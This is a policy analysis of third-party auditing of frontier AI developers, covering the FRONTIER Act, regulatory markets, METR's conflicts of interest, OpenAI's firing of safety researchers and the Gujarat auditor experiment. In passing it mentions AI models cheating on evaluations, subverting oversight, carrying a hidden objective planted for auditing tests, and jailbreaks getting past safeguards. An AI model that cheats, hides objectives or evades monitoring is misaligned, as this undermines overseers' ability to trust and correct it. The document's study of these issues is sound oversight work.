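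The first reports came out in late 2024. Large accounting and consulting firms did most of the audits, and many of the overall opinions were negative. Under the Commission's rules, one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform that met 49 duties and failed one would get the same overall opinion as one that failed all 50. The conclusions on individual duties are therefore much more useful than the overall opinion.

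The auditors found it easier to check specific duties than broad ones. They could test whether a platform had a working complaints system, but they had no agreed standard for judging whether it had assessed its risks to elections or children well enough. In such cases they often relied on the platform's own interpretation of the duty. Some also declined to reach conclusions on matters the Commission was already investigating, which tended to be the ones outsiders most wanted to know about.

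A platform must answer its auditor's recommendations within a month. It can reject one if it explains why and describes what it will do instead. Platforms have accepted many recommendations, often by promising better records or internal controls, and disputed others. The audits changed some procedures, at least by the companies' own account, but whether they made the platforms safer for users is much less clear. A later auditor can confirm that a company now records its decisions without learning whether those decisions improved.

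There is also little sign that the audits led to punishment. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the Act, partly over its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. But it had opened the case in December 2023 and published preliminary findings in July 2024, months before the first audit reports appeared. The reports therefore can't have started the case, though they may have added evidence.

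### Auditing a promise or judging whether it is good enough

The frontier AI laws have almost no track record. Illinois's audit duty doesn't begin until 2028, and California hasn't yet designated a verifier or opened its register. Developers that signed the EU code use outside evaluators, but many did so before the code existed. The Commission could not enforce the AI Act's rules on their models until August 2026.

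An audit like Illinois's might fail if a developer promises only "appropriate" testing. The developer could ask a dangerous model ten easy questions, and the auditor might have nothing to report.

As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to hire an auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own frameworks. The largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also need a government-licensed IVO to judge whether their frameworks and safeguards were adequate. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* supports this combination because it avoids writing detailed technical standards into law.

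The IVO would report at least every six months and send each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't edit it first. The developer would have to provide unredacted records and access to staff, and the report would have to describe any serious limits on what the IVO could see. This would give the IVO a legal right to much of what Apollo and METR had to negotiate for.

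The bill also gives IVOs a reason to be blunt about problems. The government would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models the IVO had verified turned out to have inadequate protection against catastrophe. The IVO could keep its licence if it showed that it had identified the problem and recommended a good enough fix that the developer failed to make.

The bill's weak point is its standard for what counts as adequate. It requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the size and probability of both, but doesn't explain how to weigh faster drug discovery against a small chance of a massacre. Commerce Department regulations might narrow the question. If they don't, private verifiers would be making one of the most political judgements in AI governance.

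LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House received the bill on 23 July and sent it to committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican author, hoped for a hearing in November. Lau and colleagues report that his Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, is rewriting the bill, and that her version would add audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January, supporters will have to introduce it again.

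The rewrite matters a lot to Illinois because the original bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in areas including third-party audits. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that under Trahan's outline of 19 November, state laws that are more protective would survive, though she hadn't released the full text. Illinois has prepared for a federal law. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the state can let developers satisfy its audit requirement by complying with federal rules that are at least equivalent.

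Governments without a frontier developer are mostly further behind. Schwab and colleagues found no binding evaluation duty on developers outside the EU. They also report that almost all of the evaluation bodies in the 20 jurisdictions they studied lack the power to act on their findings, so a body that discovered a dangerous model would have to persuade someone else to intervene.

### Regulatory markets

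A more ambitious proposal would have private organisations write and enforce rules as well as check compliance. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, argue that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, while industry standards leave questions of value to people nobody elected. They propose that governments set the outcomes they want and competing private regulators work out how to achieve them.

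The government might define the required outcome as a number, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions, or as a principle, such as no unjustified discrimination in hiring. Private regulators would apply for a licence by showing that their methods achieve that outcome. AI companies, or the businesses using AI, would then have to choose a licensed regulator, pay it and obey its rules. The government would audit the regulators and could take away their licences.

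Under this system, New York City would have decided what level of discrimination was acceptable, and a regulator whose clients kept publishing ratios of 0.63 might lose its licence. Hadfield and Clark also expect competition to produce better technology. For example, a private regulator of banks might build software that continuously samples their transactions. A regulator could also work in many countries, with a licence from each.

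They first proposed the idea in 2019 and don't claim it would work everywhere. Clark works at Anthropic, which might one day choose among these regulators.

The obvious danger is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator. Suppose a strict regulator would earn $10 million a year and keep its licence for ten years, while a lenient one would attract more clients and earn $30 million. Each year there is a chance *q* that the government catches the lenient one and ends its business, so

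lenient regulator's expected ten-year income = $30 million × (1 − (1 − *q*)¹⁰) / *q*

If the government has a 10% chance of catching the lenient regulator each year (*q* = 10%), that regulator can expect about $195 million, compared with $100 million for the strict one. Leniency remains more profitable until *q* reaches about 29%.

If a regulator let fraudulent transactions rise from 1,000 to 2,000 in every million, the government would probably soon notice. A failure to control catastrophic risk is much harder to detect because catastrophes are rare. Suppose a strict regulator keeps the annual chance of catastrophe at each client to 1%, and a lenient one lets it reach 2%. If each has five clients for five years, and the risks are independent, the strict regulator has a 78% chance of seeing no catastrophe and the lenient one has a 60% chance. After five years without a catastrophe, the government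 would have learned very little about which regulator it had licensed.

The government would then have to judge the regulators' methods, which requires the technical skill that Hadfield and Clark think it lacks. It could instead measure something that happens more often, such as attackers getting past a model's safeguards. That would help, but regulators would have a reason to improve the measured number and neglect everything else.

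Car inspections provide some evidence of this danger. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce and colleagues studied about 28 million emissions tests in New York State, where private garages apply a standard set by the government. Garages with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of cars, apparently because drivers whose cars failed were likely to go elsewhere next time. A frontier developer would be a much more valuable customer than a driver, and each regulator would have very few such customers.

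Hadfield and Clark want governments to make rules about how private regulators compete, and such rules could stop companies from choosing their own regulator. A government could assign each developer a regulator at random and pay for it from a common fund. Experiments on auditor pay suggest that such changes make auditors more honest. But regulators that can't win clients have less reason to invest in better methods, and that incentive was the main advantage of a market. Competition may be worth keeping for everyday harms that a government can count, but for catastrophic risks it seems safer to give it up than to let a developer choose who regulates it.

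## When one organisation holds several roles

Developers choose who examines them, and several have chosen METR. METR also helped invent the safety frameworks these companies follow, and it tests the models those frameworks cover. It has therefore held three roles, shaping information, brokering norms and implementing measures, often with the same few companies. This can make METR better at each role, but it also gives METR reasons to be lenient towards its own ideas and the developers that give it access.

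### METR's overlapping jobs

METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* METR was still part of ARC in September 2023, when it proposed responsible scaling policies and Anthropic published the first one.

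Paul Christiano, who then headed ARC, was also one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect some of the company's directors. According to Anthropic, he left the trust in April 2024 to work for the US government. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, so this overlap isn't a sign of corruption. But it does make Anthropic's quick adoption of the idea weaker evidence that METR could persuade companies it had no ties to.

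METR has since taken on more work that could affect its judgement of developers. Its president testified to the US Senate in September 2026 about incidents involving AI agents. It has a contract to advise the European AI Office on loss-of-control risks, while using computing credits from companies that the office regulates. According to METR's *Careers*, the organisation also contributed to AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations. AEF-1 covers matters such as an evaluator's access, resources and freedom to reach its own conclusions, so others could judge METR by a standard it helped to write.

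Some of this overlap helps. When METR criticised Anthropic's staff survey on AI and research speed, it used knowledge that a newcomer would have lacked. It drew on its own earlier research, which had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions, and on non-public evidence that Anthropic had shared during other projects.

The danger is what accountants call a self-review threat, which arises when people judge work they helped to create. METR may find it easier to report that a company applied its framework badly than to conclude that frameworks don't work. To its credit, METR has already turned against part of the approach it helped to establish. In its June 2026 report to donors, it called regular assessments of a whole company "much more promising" than assessments of one model at its release.

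METR also used to reject the title of auditor. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes METR as saying that it had not meant to claim to be "providing meaningful oversight or accountability", and that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude did not amount to audits. It wanted to develop methods that governments, companies or other evaluators could use. By the autumn of 2026 it had a team working inside Anthropic, and politicians and journalists were treating it as one of the main checks on the industry, though it still can't compel a company to act.

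### Who pays METR

In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. CNBC (2026) compares this with the $13.6 million in total contributions that METR reported for 2024 in its tax filing. Although METR has clearly become much richer, the figures measure different things, because donors may pay a commitment over several years. In 2024, for example, a group of philanthropists backed Project Canary, a joint effort by METR and RAND to test models for dangerous abilities. METR's share was about $17 million of the $38 million total, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). That is more than all the contributions METR reported for the year, so the 2024 figure must leave out at least some of the grant.

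The group behind that grant includes the Gates Foundation and MacKenzie Scott, according to RAND (2024). RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had been another of Anthropic's first trustees until December 2023.

METR names many other donors, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street and Britain's AI Security Institute. The list gives no amounts. METR has taken no money from AI companies, and it can't accept donations from employees of frontier developers or at their direction. The website's summary of this rule doesn't mention former employees, who may still own shares.

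In September 2026 the writer Kevin Bass claimed that Anthropic was indirectly funding METR, its own evaluator. According to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*, he argued that Dustin Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help to fund the Good Ventures foundation and Coefficient Giving, which in turn support METR. Protos did not verify this. Moskovitz said that a foundation holds all of his shares, and Coefficient Giving's chief executive replied that the shares had not gone to his organisation. METR's list of donors names neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving, but the list is incomplete and includes pooled funds whose donors it doesn't identify.

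METR has a firmer link to Anthropic through donors that METR does name. It has received money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main funder, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Eric Schmidt, who co-founded Schmidt Sciences, invested in the same round, as Anthropic announced at the time. Both men could therefore profit if Anthropic does well. For this to bias METR's work, a donor would have to care more about his shares than about the risks he pays METR to study, and METR would have to go along with him. METR's published criticism that Anthropic's risk report failed to support its conclusion is some evidence against this.

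Donors could also push METR the other way. Many of them give because they fear that people will lose control of AI, and a series of reassuring reports might lead them to give less.

METR's dependence on developers for access is probably a bigger problem than its dependence on donors. A donor who disliked a report could only stop giving, while a developer could withhold the access METR needs to write the next one. METR told its donors in June that "unprecedented access" had made its risk report possible, so losing that access could also reduce its donations. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had already admitted to feeling this kind of pressure.

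Outsiders may not be able to check every tie. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to siloed within METR. These levels apply to its funding and its relationships with developers as well as to technical secrets.

### Evaluators with something to sell

Other evaluators have customers, including Apollo, which sells software that monitors AI coding agents. One of the claims Apollo will assess at OpenAI is that the company could detect the reasoning behind subversion. Finding OpenAI's detection weak would strengthen the case for products like Apollo's, but if Apollo hopes to sell to OpenAI, it has a reason to stay friendly. There is no evidence that either incentive has affected Apollo's work. Selling monitoring software may even help Apollo as an evaluator, because engineers who build monitors learn how they fail, and sales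 to other customers make Apollo less dependent on any one developer.

Goodfire sells tools and research on the inner workings of models. It announced that Anthropic was among the investors in its $50 million funding round in April 2025. Goodfire now works inside OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. People usually worry that an evaluator will judge its shareholder too favourably, but here OpenAI might also worry about what its competitor's partner could learn.

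Investors want growth, which for an evaluator means more customers. CNBC reports that Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds tests for particular industries, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, speaking to CNBC, asked whether an auditor who published an unfavourable report would lose business.

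*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about as much from other work for Enron as from the audit, and failed to stop the company's fraud. Among the embedded evaluators, Accenture is the closest parallel, because it has other business with Anthropic, the company it examines.

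### People who change employers

Staff who move between organisations create ties between them. Holden Karnofsky co-founded the organisation now called Coefficient Giving, helped METR frame its 2023 proposal and later joined Anthropic. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Miles Brundage was at OpenAI in 2020 when he led a report, which OpenAI summarised, calling for a task force on how to conduct and fund third-party audits. He has since left, and his *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes standards for auditing his former employer.

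People who move between organisations can bring good habits as well as loyalties. An evaluator who has worked at a developer knows which records to ask for. But she may also have friends there, own shares in the company or want her old job back.

People also move from evaluators to developers. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni led an influential 2025 paper on monitoring the reasoning of AI models when Korbak worked at Britain's AI Security Institute and Balesni at Apollo. Both then joined OpenAI and helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

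OpenAI dismissed them around the start of October 2026, along with a third safety researcher, Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR. The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI told him verbally, without details, that it had fired him over how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believed the real reason was his warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said the company had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of its intellectual property.

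OpenAI denies that it dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the breach went beyond what the researchers had described, according to a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. It declined to debate the details in public. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which people familiar with the matter said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

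The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Both sides could be partly right, since someone whose job is to talk to METR could still break a rule about what to tell it, especially if the rule was unclear. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. OpenAI instead signed an agreement with METR in November.

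The dismissals may have done harm anyway. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and feared that their personal phones would be searched for messages to outsiders. An evaluator with a generous contract may still learn little from employees who think they could lose their jobs for talking.

### Is METR a meaningful check?

SE Gyges wrote an essay titled *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, and a sceptic can make a good case that METR is not. Anthropic decides whether METR gets access, METR helped design the kind of policy it is checking, and the two organisations draw on the same small circle of people and investors. METR can't fine Anthropic or delay a model, and if Anthropic ignores a critical report, METR can only publish another.

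*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) argues that to be independent, evaluators need control over their priorities, methods and publications, and over whether the work continues. In the 12 evaluation projects it studied in Africa, groups that designed the tests but didn't control the infrastructure had partial independence at most. METR is far richer than those groups, and the terms for its embedded team give it a lot of control over what it studies and publishes. But it doesn't own the models it tests, and no law requires Anthropic to continue the arrangement.

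The best reply to the sceptic is that few people could do this work, and that a developer will show its secrets only to people it trusts. METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees, and Barnes told Business Insider that it was struggling to hire researchers even after raising so much money. She explains in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR needs people who might otherwise work at frontier developers and has to compete with those companies' rapidly rising pay. A rule against hiring anyone who had ever worked at a developer would have excluded Barnes. Ryan Greenblatt, the third investigator of the Hugging Face attack, came from Redwood Research and now appears on METR's staff list, which suggests how small the field is.

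This reply explains why METR may be the best evaluator available, but it doesn't show that the present arrangement is good enough. Anthropic might trust METR because it keeps secrets, which is harmless, or because it seldom causes embarrassment, which would be a problem. It is hard to tell which until METR finds something that Anthropic badly wants to hide.

Relying on one trusted organisation also creates a security risk. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key to public models and later probed its systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information, but a more successful attack could expose several developers at once.

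METR can be a meaningful check on Anthropic without being a perfect one. It has already got Anthropic to discuss research acceleration more openly, which probably wouldn't have happened without someone inside who understood the subject. But so far, whether METR could force a decision Anthropic doesn't want depends on Anthropic.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from a two-year experiment that Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran in the Indian state of Gujarat and described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat required many industrial plants to hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution. The plants chose and paid the auditors, much as a developer might choose and pay an evaluator.

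The researchers worked with the state regulator and 473 plants. They left about half of the plants under the old system and changed several things for the rest:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
- Independent engineers returned to some of the plants and repeated a random sample of the readings.
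- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at once became more honest only at the plants under the new one, so their incentives seem to have mattered more than their characters.

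Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations. If emissions followed a bell curve, a drop of that size would make a plant in the middle of the ranking cleaner than about 58% of plants. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator once it knew their actual emissions.

### What carries over to AI

Separating the auditor's choice and pay from the company would be just as possible in AI. It could matter even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose a developer has a borderline case for releasing a model, and each of five honest evaluators has an independent 40% chance of accepting it. An evaluator chosen at random will accept it 40% of the time. But if the developer can guess which evaluators are sympathetic, its chance of finding at least one is

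1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 92%

Real evaluators' opinions would be less independent than this, which would reduce the advantage but not remove it.

However, random assignment requires enough qualified evaluators. SecureBio, which specialises in biology, can't easily replace Apollo, which specialises in deception. If only two or three evaluators could do each kind of work, a developer would soon know them all.

Rechecks are the hardest part to copy. An engineer in Gujarat could return to the same chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit. But METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR counted cheating, so two evaluators could disagree widely even if neither did anything wrong. Paying evaluators for agreeing with a second evaluator might teach them to guess what the other will say and leave out surprising findings.

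A recheck would work better on narrow facts, such as whether the company ran a promised test or whether a jailbreak still gets past the safeguards. Researchers can also plant a flaw in a model and see who finds it. In 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded, and the one that failed had only the kind of access an ordinary customer gets. A test like this has a known answer against which to check evaluators' findings, though a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that developed by itself.

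Gujarat's plants also answered to a regulator that could punish them. More honest reports about AI may change little where nobody has the power to act on them.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Main difficulty in AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Pooled funding** | An evaluator fears losing a developer's fees | Developers may influence the fund, and they still control access |
| **Random assignment** | A developer picks a sympathetic evaluator | There are few evaluators, with different skills |
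| **Rechecks** | An evaluator is careless or dishonest | Honest evaluators can disagree about the result |
| **Cooling-off periods** | An evaluator hopes for a job at the developer, or has just left one | They shrink an already small field |
| **Publication rights** | A developer can suppress bad news | A developer may respond by sharing less |
| **Accreditation** | An evaluator lacks skill or hides a conflict | Established evaluators may write the rules to suit themselves |

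Koivula and Tlaie have the most detailed plan for pooled funding. Each leading developer would pay about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which they estimate would be $10 million to $50 million per company. The fund would both choose and pay the evaluators. If four companies each paid $10 million, the fund would receive $40 million, about three times what METR received in 2024.

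Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum could start the fund. This is practical because the Forum's members have the money, but they are also the companies the evaluators would examine. Koivula and Tlaie therefore propose that an independent nonprofit run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The arrangement would still be voluntary, so a developer that disliked the fund's choice of evaluator could withdraw.

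Government oversight would help with that. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, told CNBC that evaluators who depend on developers for revenue might "start rubber-stamping stuff". He proposes government licensing. Fathom isn't neutral either, since it helped draft language for the FRONTIER Act, but his worry fits what happened in Gujarat. Accreditation alone wouldn't be enough, because an accredited auditor still has a reason to please a client who can replace her. California's new register of auditors will therefore need other protections too.

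Strict cooling-off periods seem premature while METR can't fill its vacancies. A narrower rule would stop evaluators from assessing a company they recently left or still own shares in, but let them assess its competitors. This would address Koivula and Tlaie's concern about shares, which former employees often can't sell for some time. Koivula and Tlaie also want evaluators to rotate between companies after a set period. That would limit friendships between evaluators and company staff, but an evaluator who has spent a year learning how Anthropic works is more useful there in the second year. A developer could keep one experienced team of evaluators and regularly bring in another to check its conclusions.

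Publication rights are the easiest to introduce and could begin immediately, since they need only a change to the contract. They do little good if employees are afraid to tell evaluators anything worth publishing. Koivula and Tlaie propose a protected channel through which evaluators could report interference, with penalties for companies that retaliate. The OpenAI dismissals suggest that a developer's own staff need similar protection. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or to responsible people within the company, but not those who take their concerns to an outside evaluator. Legislators could extend that protection to employees who report to evaluators the developer has already agreed to admit, and still let the company punish an employee who gives its secrets to a competitor.
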